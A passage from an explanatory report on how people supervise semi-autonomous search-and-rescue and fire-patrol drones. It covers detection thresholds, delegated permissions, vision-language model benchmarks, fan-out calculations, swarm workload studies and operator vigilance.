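Judging what the camera has filmed is harder to delegate, because someone has to check the software's false alerts. A drone that takes 100 images a minute brings back 2,400 from its 24 minutes over the moor. If the software raises one false alert per 200 images, there are 12 to check, which takes 4 minutes at 20 seconds each. At one per 20 images, there are 120, which take 40 minutes, longer than the search itself.

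The obvious response is to make the software stricter, but a stricter setting also misses more people. In the plan that covers the three slopes, there is a 24% chance that the walker is visible in the images at all. Suppose the strict setting would flag her 70% of the time when she is visible and the sensitive one 95% of the time. (These two rates are assumptions, and an agency would have to measure its own.)

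| | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts in 2,400 images | 12 | 120 |
| Time to check them | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Chance that the software flags her | 17% | 23% |
| Chance that she is visible but not flagged | 7% | 1% |

The sensitive setting requires 36 more minutes of checking and raises the chance of finding her by 6 percentage points. The extra checking is worthwhile if a second person can review images on the ground, but a lone operator cannot do it during the flight.

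The last row is the dangerous one because, if the screen shows only alerts, nobody sees the images in that 7%. The crew then can't tell such a flight from one that never passed near her.

A miss also skews the rest of the search. After a flight with no confirmed find, software that assumes an 80% chance of detection lowers the probability that she is on each slope from 10% to 2.6%. But on the strict setting the real chance of detection was only 56% (0.8 × 0.7), so the probability should be 5.3%. The planner therefore gives about half the weight it should to ground where the drone may have just filmed her. Its detection model must describe the camera and the detection software together, at the setting the crew is using.

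One remedy is to have a person look through the images that triggered no alert. At 8 metres per second and 60 metres up, each patch of ground appears in about ten images in a row, so viewing one image in five still covers all the ground. That is 480 images, or 24 minutes at 3 seconds each. A crew with less time can start with the ground where she is most likely to be. The same overlap can multiply false alerts, because one warm rock may set off ten in a row. Robinson and colleagues had their robots match repeated detections by location before sending them, which cut the number that reached the operator.

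The example search rules given earlier let the drone take up to five one-minute looks without being asked and give the operator ten seconds to veto each one. Checking an alert takes 20 seconds, so the drone will often turn before the operator has decided. With 12 false alerts spread over 24 minutes, it would also use up all five looks in about the first ten minutes. A crew that sees these problems in training could make the drone wait 20 seconds, or reserve these looks for high-confidence alerts.

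### Permission to track a possible victim

DroneResponse, a project at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, turns such choices into permissions that people can change during a mission. The researchers designed it with firefighters in nearby South Bend. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (Cleland-Huang and Agrawal, 2020) describes the project's river-rescue scenario, in which the incident commander marks a stretch of river and the software divides it among several drones. A drone that detects a possible victim starts tracking, raises an alert and streams marked-up video. The commander checks the video and sends the rescue boat.

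In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) explain that whether a drone may start tracking without asking depends on its confidence and its permissions. If it has permission, it switches to tracking as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold, and notifies the other drones. Otherwise, it must wait for a person to confirm the sighting. Removing this permission moves the decision from level 7 to level 5 on the ten-level scale.

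Operators can raise the threshold or withdraw the permission, for instance in weather that the vision software was never trained on. They can also give a drone more freedom after it has classified objects accurately for a while. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same approach to returning home on a low battery. If a drone has found somebody in the sea and no one else is near, the system can switch off the automatic return, so that the drone eventually lands in the water and acts as a beacon. A person may switch the automatic return back on.

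Permissions like these are useful only if the operator can tell how the drone is using them. The firefighters and researchers therefore had the drones send explanations on request, such as "flying lower than normal at 10 meters due to low visibility".

Agrawal and colleagues don't recommend a particular threshold, and an agency can't safely take one from the software's manual, because a confidence of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance that the shape is a person. An agency can check this by collecting 100 exercise alerts with scores around 0.8 and counting how many were right.

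Tracking also needs a higher threshold than alerting. On the strict setting above, a flight produces an average of 12 false alerts and has a 17% chance of producing a true one, so about one alert in 70 is the walker. That rate is acceptable when a person can check each alert by looking at a picture for 20 seconds, but a drone that automatically tracked every alert would use up its battery following false ones, such as sheep.

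The 2020 work is a design that the team developed from several rescue scenarios and applied on paper to a building fire. The team had not yet built these permission models into its flying system, so there are no results on whether they help crews find people faster or keep control.

### Vision-language models as search partners

An ordinary detector recognises only the kinds of object in its training data. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can also describe an unfamiliar object and comment on whether it matters to the case. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the DroneResponse team, describes a model that recognised a damaged bicycle as a possible sign of a lost cyclist. But when the researchers added that the missing bicycle was red, the model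 gave contradictory answers to the same question about a blue one, once dismissing it and once calling it relevant.

Their system, CAIRN, therefore limits how a drone may use the model's output. It keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, rather than for each patch of ground. The strategies cover the region around the last known point, trails, waterways, shelters and contours. In one example, region search stands at 65% and waterways at 12%. Suppose a drone then finds the missing girl's red hat in a lake. The software combines scores for the clue's relevance, the certainty of the detection and the certainty of the interpretation. If all three are "high", it multiplies the probability for waterways by 1.8 and rescales all five probabilities to add up to 100%. Waterways rises to 20% and region search falls to 59%.

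When one strategy is clearly ahead, a drone may act within it or switch to it without asking, but any other switch needs a person's approval. The drone in this example would have to ask before switching from the region search to the lake. When several strategies are nearly tied, the drone may switch among them and only has to inform the operator. Separate limits on battery, height and airspace apply whatever the model recommends.

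This rule gives drones the most freedom when the software's estimates of where to look are least certain. That is defensible because switching between nearly equal strategies carries little risk. But a commander who has just spoken to the family could also help most at these times, so the notice to the operator should include a prompt for corrections.

The update is crude. It would take three clues as strong as the hat for waterways to overtake region search, which seems slow when the clue is a child's own clothing. The software can also lower a strategy's weight by the share of its ground that the drones have covered. A drone that had flown over 70% of the moorland wood would cut the wood's weight by 70%, but if its camera reveals one person in five, the flight has ruled out only 14% of the wood.

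Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation with seven lost-person profiles, 20 clues and three locations. It generally behaved as they intended. In the example they describe, a drone found the girl by the lake after an operator approved the switch. They had not yet compared it with an ordinary grid search. Each step that used the language model (GPT-4o) took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning steps for one clue would take at least two and a half minutes, during which a drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres. Newer models may be faster, but the crew should still decide whether the drone waits near a clue or flies on.

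Models that steer the whole search have done poorly so far. *ESARBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 600 simulated rescue tasks in four landscapes modelled on real places in China, with clues such as tents and backpacks. All the methods used the same detection software, so the test mostly compared how they moved the aircraft.

| How the drone chose where to go | Victims located | Score after deducting for time used |
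|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.7% | 2.5 |
| Language model alone, from the front camera | 3.5% | 1.8 |
| Classical exploration of unmapped ground | 8.2% | 2.1 |
| Image-text matching to rank unmapped ground | 9.1% | 3.2 |
| Best agent with a language model and a 3D map | 13.9% | 0.9 |

The language model was useful only when combined with a map and a way of moving designed for aircraft. Even the best agent missed six victims out of seven, and its low time score implies that it typically used over 90% of the time allowed. Zhang and colleagues point out that such agents cannot judge well when they have searched enough, which supports letting the incident commander decide when to end a search. The researchers adapted the agents from other navigation tasks and ran them on a single model, Qwen3.5-Plus, so purpose-built systems may do much better.

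Newer designs move in that direction. *SkySearcher* (2026) combines a small vision-language model with a simple map and a planner that chooses the next viewpoint by how much information it should yield. It relies little on cloud computing, which helps on a moor with no phone signal.

There is even less evidence about the people who work with these models. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026), seven participants monitored a simulated triage mission, in which a drone helps responders decide which casualties need help first. With a model interpreting the mission and prompting them, participants rated mental demand at 1.4 out of 5, down from 2.3, and effort at 1.4, down from 2.4. They rated trust in the assistant at 4.6 out of 5.

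The tasks lasted about five minutes, and Saha and colleagues didn't report whether participants made better decisions or noticed when the assistant was wrong. High trust after five minutes could as easily be a warning sign as a success. An agency that tries such an assistant should plant a few wrong answers in an exercise, such as a blue bicycle marked as relevant, and count how many the operators catch.

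### Why following a person needs its own permission

A rescue drone that follows the wrong walker wastes a few minutes, but a police drone that follows the wrong person records where they go, which door they open and who meets them. Cancelling the alert doesn't undo that. The person may also notice the drone and run, which can look like guilt to an officer watching the video.

A confidence threshold doesn't prevent a drone from following someone without good reason. The score measures how strongly the image matches a person, or perhaps a man in a red jacket. Even a score of 0.99 doesn't show that the police have a good reason to follow that man. If "react to alerts" is a single permission that includes following, an agency that only wanted quicker looks at warm spots has also authorised its drones to follow people.

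Police software should therefore have a separate switch for following a person, which is off by default. Within legal limits, a named officer can turn it on to follow one person for one recorded reason, and it turns off after a few minutes unless the officer renews it. If the drone loses sight of the person, for instance under trees, the officer should have to approve following again before it resumes, because the next person to come out may be somebody else.

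### What counts as an anomaly on patrol

A search drone looks for one person whose description the crew has, while a patrol drone looks for anything that deserves attention. Somebody has to define what that includes. One way is to list events, such as smoke, a fight or a person lying on the ground. Saha and colleagues mention a city patrol system that detects street fights and fallen people and recommends a response without human supervision. The other way is to let software learn what is normal on the route and flag whatever differs.

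Unusual behaviour is mostly harmless, so the second way can raise false alarms, though it seems more flexible. Software that learned what is normal at the forest edge from summer afternoons would probably flag a birdwatcher who stands still for an hour, a night-shift worker walking home at dawn and a family gathering mushrooms in October. A list also produces errors, because a sunbather and a collapsed runner look much alike from 60 metres.

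Suppose the forest patrol films 200 people a day, and one person collapses every 100 days. The software detects 90% of real collapses and wrongly flags 2% of the people who are fine. Over 100 days it raises about 400 false alerts and, on average, 0.9 true ones. More than 99% of the alerts are false, which makes it hard for an operator to keep checking them carefully.

The errors also fall unevenly. A man who sleeps in a tent beside the route could set off a false alert on every lap, day after day. The overall error rate would not reveal this, since he is one of thousands of people the drone films. If officers respond to even a few of those alerts, he receives far more police attention than anyone else in the forest, though he has done nothing to justify it.

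The fire service can avoid most of this by keeping to a short list of events, each with a planned response: a closer look for smoke, a welfare check for someone lying still on two laps in a row, and no action for a person who merely seems out of place. It can silence repeat alerts about people, but not about smoke, at a spot an operator has already checked. A monthly count of false alerts by location and type would show who is affected by the mistakes, which a single accuracy figure cannot.

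## Setting how many aircraft one operator supervises

An operator who no longer steers has time to spare, and an agency may want to use that time to fly more drones. Fan-out is an estimate of how many drones one operator can handle. It is easy to calculate, but the result depends heavily on which of the operator's tasks the agency counts.

### The formula and its correction

Crandall (2009) defines the two times that fan-out depends on. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without the operator. Interaction time is how long the operator needs, on average, to restore or maintain that performance. While one drone manages alone, the operator can help the others, so:

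fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can supervise, is 90/30 + 1 = 4. The 1 is the drone that the operator is helping. The operator helps each drone in turn and gets back to the first just as its 90 seconds run out.

Olsen and Wood tested the measure on people directing simulated robots in a search. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, and Olsen and Wood expected that number to vary greatly between tasks.

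Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Suppose a drone over the moor can stay on course and clear of trees for 10 minutes without help. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 21. If acceptable performance also requires somebody to check each alert as it comes in, and the detection software raises one every 2 minutes, the fan-out drops to 5 for the same drone and operator.

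The formula also assumes that help always arrives on time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each 30-second interaction comes after 15 seconds of waiting, the estimate falls from four to 90/45 + 1 = 3. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. (The time the operator spends working out what to do is also a wait for the drone, but it is already part of the interaction time.)

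Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones that flew planned routes and needed new instructions when something unexpected happened. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, enough to reduce it from nine to three. Most of the delay occurred because operators didn't notice problems. The estimate fell by 36% even for highly automated drones that needed attention only for exceptions.

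The corrected figure is still an upper limit. In the example without waiting, four drones keep an operator busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the operator busy 75% of the time and two drones 50%, so a cautious agency would start with two.

### Why an average load misleads

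Suppose instead that each drone needs 30 seconds of help every 5 minutes on average. Four drones keep the operator busy 40% of the time, and the simple formula would allow ten. But if the drones need help at random moments, there is about a 26% chance (1 − exp(−3 × 30/300)) that at least one of the other three will need help during a 30-second interaction. Four drones make 48 requests an hour, so two requests overlap about 12 times an hour.

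| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Chance that another drone calls during an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 26% |
| 6 | 60% | 39% |
| 8 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 59% |

When only one drone is waiting, the wait averages about 15 seconds. This delay matters little if the drone hovers, but a drone that keeps flying at 8 metres per second covers 120 metres in that time, possibly towards whatever required the operator's help.

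Drones' calls for the operator's attention often cluster more than random calls would. A gust of wind or a lost phone signal can affect every drone at once, and drones that took off together run low on battery together. An agency can at least spread out the low-battery calls by launching the drones a few minutes apart.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots practical tasks, estimates that ten robots sharing one operator would keep that person busy on average only 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. But it warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. The estimate comes from measurements of one robot, and nobody ran ten together.

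### One commander and about 100 robots

These small numbers seem hard to reconcile with the findings of Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from a November 2021 field exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. A team funded by DARPA, a military research agency, sent small drones and ground robots through the town to gather information and find targets. One person, the swarm commander, directed them from a room with no view of the robots.

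The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature of the town. A typical order was to survey a building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby and planned their routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its job automatically.

One order went to many robots, which explains most of the apparent conflict with fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), from another swarm project, notes that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if each works independently, but a shared command reduces the interaction time per robot. An operator with a fan-out of four can direct 40 aircraft with the same effort if each "drone" is a group of ten. This works as long as the whole group needs the same instruction, but a single drone with a failing battery still needs individual attention.

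Adams and colleagues measured workload with sensors. Two commanders, who normally took turns, each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone picked up their speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used the latest 30 seconds of data to estimate the mental, physical, speech and listening load. It combined these estimates with a figure for visual load into a score out of 100, with 60 or more counted as overload.

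Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates indicated overload. The paper gives this share as 3.2%, but it works out to 3.1%. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours.

The paper also says that the commanders frequently crossed the overload threshold. Both statements are true because the overload came in bursts. It occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and two of those shifts accounted for more than half of it. In one of these two, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. In those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were above the overload threshold, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift.

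The longest burst lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, long enough for a search drone flying at 8 metres per second to cover 2 kilometres. The overall figure of 3% is therefore reassuring about fatigue over a day, but not about whether the commander could have dealt with an emergency at a particular moment.

The bursts also depended less on the number of robots than one might expect. On a rainy day when the team used only simulated robots, the same commander was overloaded in 1% of estimates with 80 robots and in 9% with 26. The 4-minute burst came while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to issue orders to a restarted system. One commander felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to choose robots and had to pick each one by hand. At one point they had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, and a mistake could have endangered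 the safety crew.

Workload scores do not measure whether the commander can still control the drones. Later in the same shift as the longest burst, some older drones began falling out of the sky in strong wind. The commander's display had stopped receiving the robots' positions, so for a few minutes no one could recall the remaining drones of that model.

The workload scores also have weaknesses. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual load was a fixed average from a model of someone supervising one aircraft. The commander's job was largely visual, but this score could not rise when there was too much to look at, so the count may miss some overload. The count may also include some false overload, because stress raises the heart rate, and Adams and colleagues think this sometimes inflated the physical load.

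The setting made the commander's job easier than most rescue work in several ways:

- Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week.
- The team had prepared the mission plans in advance and could rehearse them in a simulator.
- Printed square codes stood in for people, bombs and clues, so the software only had to read a code. Nobody had to decide whether a warm shape was a walker or a sheep.
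- The commander watched no live video. The team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact.
- Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards around the aircraft and ran the computer that passed on the orders.

The figure of 100 also needs qualifying. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 103 different robots over two hours, but some were simulated, and many stopped early because the scenario had put them out of action. The exercise is strong evidence that one trained person can give orders to a very large group of robots, but it hardly tests whether that person could also find someone in the group's video.

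### What operators lose as the fleet grows

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested smaller fleets whose drones each worked separately. Six experienced pilots wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of a city centre, with drones inspecting five buildings. The drones flew themselves, and the pilots stepped in when one lost its position, came close to a collision or could be more useful elsewhere. Each pilot did three seven-minute missions, with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in varying order. The researchers froze each mission three times to test the pilots' situation awareness.

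| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (rated from 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The pilots' awareness of individual drones dropped sharply when the fleet grew from 5 to 10, while their awareness of the mission hardly changed. An agency that judged the pilots only by output would have missed this, because 10 drones covered almost twice as much as 5. The drop in output per drone at 15 is harder to interpret because the buildings had only 532 inspection points, so the largest fleet may have been running out of points to inspect.

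With 5 drones, pilots adjusted routes to finish buildings sooner, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and reacted to problems. One licensed pilot considered 5 comfortable and 10 a stretch, and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues had calculated a fan-out of 10.6 by dividing the average time between a drone's calls for help, 263 seconds, by the length of each interaction, about 25 seconds. They didn't add 1 because the 263 seconds already include the interaction. With ten drones, a pilot would be busy 94% of the time. Keeping that below 70% would limit the fleet to seven, which fits the 5 to 10 drones that Xu and colleagues consider practical. Six pilots are too few to set the limit more precisely, and the experiment didn't cover search and rescue.

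In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, NASA researchers Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested whether software could help operators notice problems. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. In each trial, either one drone's battery drained too fast or visibility worsened for all four. In half the trials, an automated assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a response when the score reached 50. In the other half, the pilots had the same responses available but had to spot the problem themselves.

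The assistant made no significant difference to the pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness or trust. Workload averaged 21 out of 100 with it and 22 without it. The paper reports no significant difference in objective performance either. Its counts of what the pilots did look quite different:

| Event | Pilots who acted with the assistant | Pilots who acted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fault on one drone | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
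| Poor visibility for all four | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The same ten pilots flew with and without the assistant. Eight of them acted on a battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none did so only without it. If the assistant had no effect, a split that lopsided would happen by chance less than once in 100 times. So the assistant probably helped, even though the pilots' ratings hardly changed.

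The researchers had scripted the assistant's warnings to match the events, so it never raised a false alarm or gave wrong advice. Nine of the ten pilots followed its advice throughout. The results support automatic warnings about batteries and weather, but don't show that pilots would catch the assistant's mistakes.

The result for pilots without the assistant is more worrying for setting fleet sizes. Most of them missed a failing battery, even with only four drones and a light workload. In the fan-out formula, that drone's waiting time was infinite. Giving each pilot fewer drones might not be enough to solve this, since people with too little to do also stop paying attention.

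### Changing the number during a mission

Fleets also change size in flight, as drones land to recharge or others join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how these changes affect the operator's perceived workload. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of coloured drones flying as a group, whose size changed from clip to clip. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

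After a small decrease in group size, workload was generally as high as, or higher than, when the size had stayed the same. Small increases had the opposite effect and seemed to help people adjust gradually. Changes of eight or more had neither effect on workload but did affect accuracy, which was worse after a sudden increase and slightly better after a sudden decrease.

An operator struggling with six drones may therefore get little immediate relief from sending one home. This conclusion is tentative, because spotting a missing dot for seven seconds is very different from running a search, and Hunt and colleagues say that real operators would spend more of their time giving instructions and solving problems. Time on duty also matters. In *From One to Many* (2024), people's emotional arousal increased with both the number of active robots and the length of the session, and the paper suggests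 reducing the number of robots as a session goes on.

For now, it seems sensible to add drones one at a time, and to let the operator settle before launching the next.

### The case for more people than aircraft

In "The Safe Human-Robot Ratio", a chapter in a book edited by Barnes and Jentsch (2010), Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke call for more people than aircraft, nearly the opposite of the swarm researchers' conclusion. They studied urban search-and-rescue teams and asked which roles one person could safely combine, based on what a person in each role has to look at. Someone searching the video for a survivor, for example, cannot also watch the aircraft's distance from a wall.

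The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (2015) drew on this work in slides for a NASA event. It rejected what it called the "Air Traffic Control Metaphor Fallacy", the idea that one person can supervise several drones as a controller supervises several aircraft, and can take over any drone that gets into trouble. The comparison is misleading because each airliner already has pilots who know its situation. An operator who takes over a drone in trouble has to learn its situation first, while the other drones fly unsupervised.

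Current staffing is closer to Murphy and Burke's position. *Live Document*, an online survey of research on people and robots, says that two or more people typically manage each rescue robot, and that an unmanned aircraft usually has at least a pilot and a camera operator. This shows what agencies have found workable with the technology they had, but it doesn't rule out better software taking over some of the roles.

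The two sides mostly disagree because they count different tasks. Fan-out often counts only the interactions needed to keep a drone flying and on its task. Adams and colleagues counted one commander, but Murphy and Burke's method would also count the people who changed batteries, watched for hazards and ran the dispatch computer, as well as anyone who had to study the video, if there had been any.

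A mission's results also depend on more work than flying safely. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres examined 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian in 2022 and found 51 human errors, including errors in delivering the images and data responders needed. None of the errors directly caused an aircraft to fail, so a study of flight safety alone could have missed most of them.

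An agency should therefore ask both how many drones one person can keep flying safely and how many people the whole mission needs. A supplier who says "one operator, ten drones" has usually answered only the first question.

### Choosing a number for a search

The moorland search is an example of how to work out both. We assume that each drone needs 30 seconds of flight help every 5 minutes, and that the detection software is on its strict setting, which raises 12 false alerts in a 24-minute flight. Each alert takes 20 seconds to check. The table shows how much of one person's time flight help and alert checks take.

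| | 1 drone | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight help | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Checking alerts | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Both | 27% | 53% | 80% | 107% |

With a limit of 70%, one person can run two drones. Two people can run four if one handles the flying and the other checks alerts. This is still two drones per person, but dividing the work leaves the pilot free 60% of the time, which helps when something goes wrong. The sensitive setting needs a second person even for a single drone.

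One drone has a 24% chance of finding the walker by searching the three open slopes. Two drones have 48 minutes of searching time between them, enough to cover the slopes and the wood and then search two of the slopes again, which raises the chance to about 30%. That gain disappears if dividing the operator's attention cuts the chance of spotting her on a slope from 80% to about 57%, with a similar loss in the wood. The crew can measure the loss in an exercise by hiding a volunteer and comparing how often operators spot the volunteer with one drone and with two.

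*Best Practices In Human Operation Of Robotic/Unmanned Vehicles* (Fincannon, Jentsch and colleagues, 2013) recommends adding vehicles for their unique capabilities and reliable autonomy. If the first drone carries a camera, for instance, a second with a loudspeaker may be more useful than a second with the same camera.

The crew also has to decide what happens when two incidents coincide, because in a search they almost certainly will. Suppose one drone films somebody who looks like the walker, and the operator spends three minutes circling, comparing her clothes with the description and talking to the commander. The other drone averages 17 calls per flight, so there is nearly a 90% chance that it will call during those three minutes. The crew can agree on these rules before take-off:

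- **The other drone raises an alert:** it saves the pictures, marks the spot and flies on. The software treats that spot as unsearched until somebody has looked at the pictures.
- **The other drone has a flight problem:** it stops and hovers if it can do so safely. If nobody responds within a minute, it flies home, or lands at a site the crew has chosen if it can't get that far.
- **Both need a person at once:** the operator deals first with any aircraft that could hurt somebody, and the commander or a second crew member takes over the video of the possible walker.

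The crew should fly only one drone if no second person can take over the video and the drone can't hover or return on its own. This holds even if the table allows two, because the table describes routine searching, not the moment when the crew finds the missing person.

### Choosing a number for a patrol

A lap of the fire service's 6-kilometre loop takes 10 minutes. If each drone needs 30 seconds of flight help and raises one alert that takes a minute to check on every lap, it takes up 15% of the operator's time. Four drones would take up 60%, so one operator could supervise four if workload were the only limit.

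The benefit of each extra drone shrinks quickly. With one drone on the loop, a fire burns for an average of 5 minutes before a camera passes. The average falls to 2 minutes 30 seconds with two drones, 1 minute 40 seconds with three and 1 minute 15 seconds with four, so the fourth drone saves only 25 seconds.

The stronger reason for a third drone is that two can keep patrolling while one stays over a fire. They can space themselves out again and pass every point every 5 minutes. With only two drones, one would have to patrol alone, and the gap between visits would rise from 5 minutes to 10. Three drones take up 45% of the operator's time on an ordinary lap, so three is a reasonable choice for this loop.

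A fire may take the operator's full attention for 20 minutes while they guide crews and report where it is spreading. The two drones still on patrol will raise about four alerts in that time, so somebody else has to be ready to handle them. The duty officer could do this if they have a screen showing the same drones and have practised using it.

How often two fires overlap depends much more on the weather than on the number of drones. If fires start at random, one every 5 hours on average, the chance that another starts during a 20-minute response is about 6%. After a dry thunderstorm that starts one fire an hour, it is about 28%. An average for the whole season would hide this difference, so the fire service should set its staffing by the day's forecast. On an ordinary day the duty officer can be on call in the same building, but on a storm day a second operator should already be at a desk.

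When a second fire starts, a second drone stays over it, and the second operator takes charge of both that drone and the one still patrolling. The gap on the rest of the loop grows to 10 minutes, and the crew should tell the control room so that nobody assumes the usual cover. If no second operator is available, the drone at the new fire can still circle it and stream video to the control room, but the patrolling drone should land unless somebody is free to watch it.

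Rules may allow fewer aircraft per operator than these calculations do. Even if an agency can get permission for one pilot to fly four drones, it still has to work out who will watch the four cameras.

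## Keeping the operator attentive and able to take over

Limiting the number of drones keeps an operator from being overloaded, but an operator with too little to do can also make mistakes. Most of the pilots in the NASA wildfire simulation missed a failing battery when their workload was light. An agency that delegates more to its drones therefore has to plan how to keep the operator alert and what the drones will do when the operator is inattentive.

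### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Operators' attention fades when little happens. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with about two small tasks a minute. In the harder task, software marked the enemy tanks in a picture, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or change its recommendation. Accuracy on this task fell over the two hours, especially for students whose software was right only 60% of the time.

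The students also agreed with the software less often over time, although one theory predicted that tired people would rely on it more. A tired operator may therefore reject good suggestions as well as accept bad ones.

Over-trust is a separate problem, and it grows with reliability. Suppose the forest patrol's software makes 40 decisions a day and one in 200 is wrong. An operator who checks them all will find one mistake every five days, and might stop checking before finding the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found this complacency in experts as well as novices. It is hard to train away, so telling operators to stay alert won't be enough.

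Operators' skills also decline. The same paper repeats the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point from the 1980s that as automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often but in harder situations, and with less practice. For example, an operator who takes over for two minutes once a month gets 24 minutes of practice a year.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants spent four hours supervising simulated vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, each person watched four drones, chose areas for them to search and labelled the targets they found. The researchers filmed the participants and noted when they turned away to check a phone, read a book or fetch a snack.

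Participants were distracted for almost half the time. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), the thesis behind the experiment, found that attention to the screen declined over the session and that people who paid more attention generally performed better.

Some people coped well, though. The top performer concentrated for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for 30% to 45% of the time (the group's accounts differ), because he kept switching his attention back to the screen. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session.

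This is good news only for slow events. Suppose an operator repeatedly watches for 60 seconds and then looks away for 40. The operator is distracted 40% of the time but will be at most 40 seconds late in attending to a drone that can wait. However, if a silent notice stays on the screen for only 10 seconds, the operator will miss it completely 30% of the time.

Participants also made work for themselves. MIT News reports that the simulation needed their input 5% of the time, but they were busy for 11%. Cummings suggests that occasional busywork might keep people engaged. Hart's results suggest that the kind of busywork matters, because people who did more in the simulation were better at finding and destroying targets but made it harder for the software to track targets. Logging the ground the drone has covered is probably safer than adjusting its route.

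### Alerts to bring attention back

The same laboratory then tried to produce the runner-up's habit artificially. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had nine students each complete two four-hour sessions with four simulated vehicles. In one session, the students heard doorbell-like chimes through headphones at a rate that rose and fell in a regular cycle.

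The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants found it confusing to be prompted to pay attention when they already were.

The test was not fair because these students were hardly bored. They were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment. The most distracted student seemed to follow the rhythm of the chimes. He scored above the group's average with them and below it without them, but his own score was lower with the chimes, possibly because that was his first session. One person's mixed result justifies another experiment, but it isn't enough evidence to buy an alert system.

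A better alert might sound only when the operator has done nothing for a while, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest studying alerts based on how people interact with the system. But an operator can respond without paying attention. Train drivers have long had to hold down a pedal or acknowledge a signal regularly to prove that they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers learn to respond automatically, even when they have lost track of what is happening.

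Prompts that check the operator's attention should require an answer that depends on the mission. "Which area is the drone searching, and when must it turn back?" is a better prompt than a button marked "OK". A search crew can also use battery changes as breaks. If the pilot and the person watching the video swap jobs after every 24-minute flight, nobody does the same monitoring for two hours.

### Approval before action, or a veto afterwards

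An inattentive operator causes delays when the drone needs approval, and lets mistakes through when the drone acts unless somebody objects.

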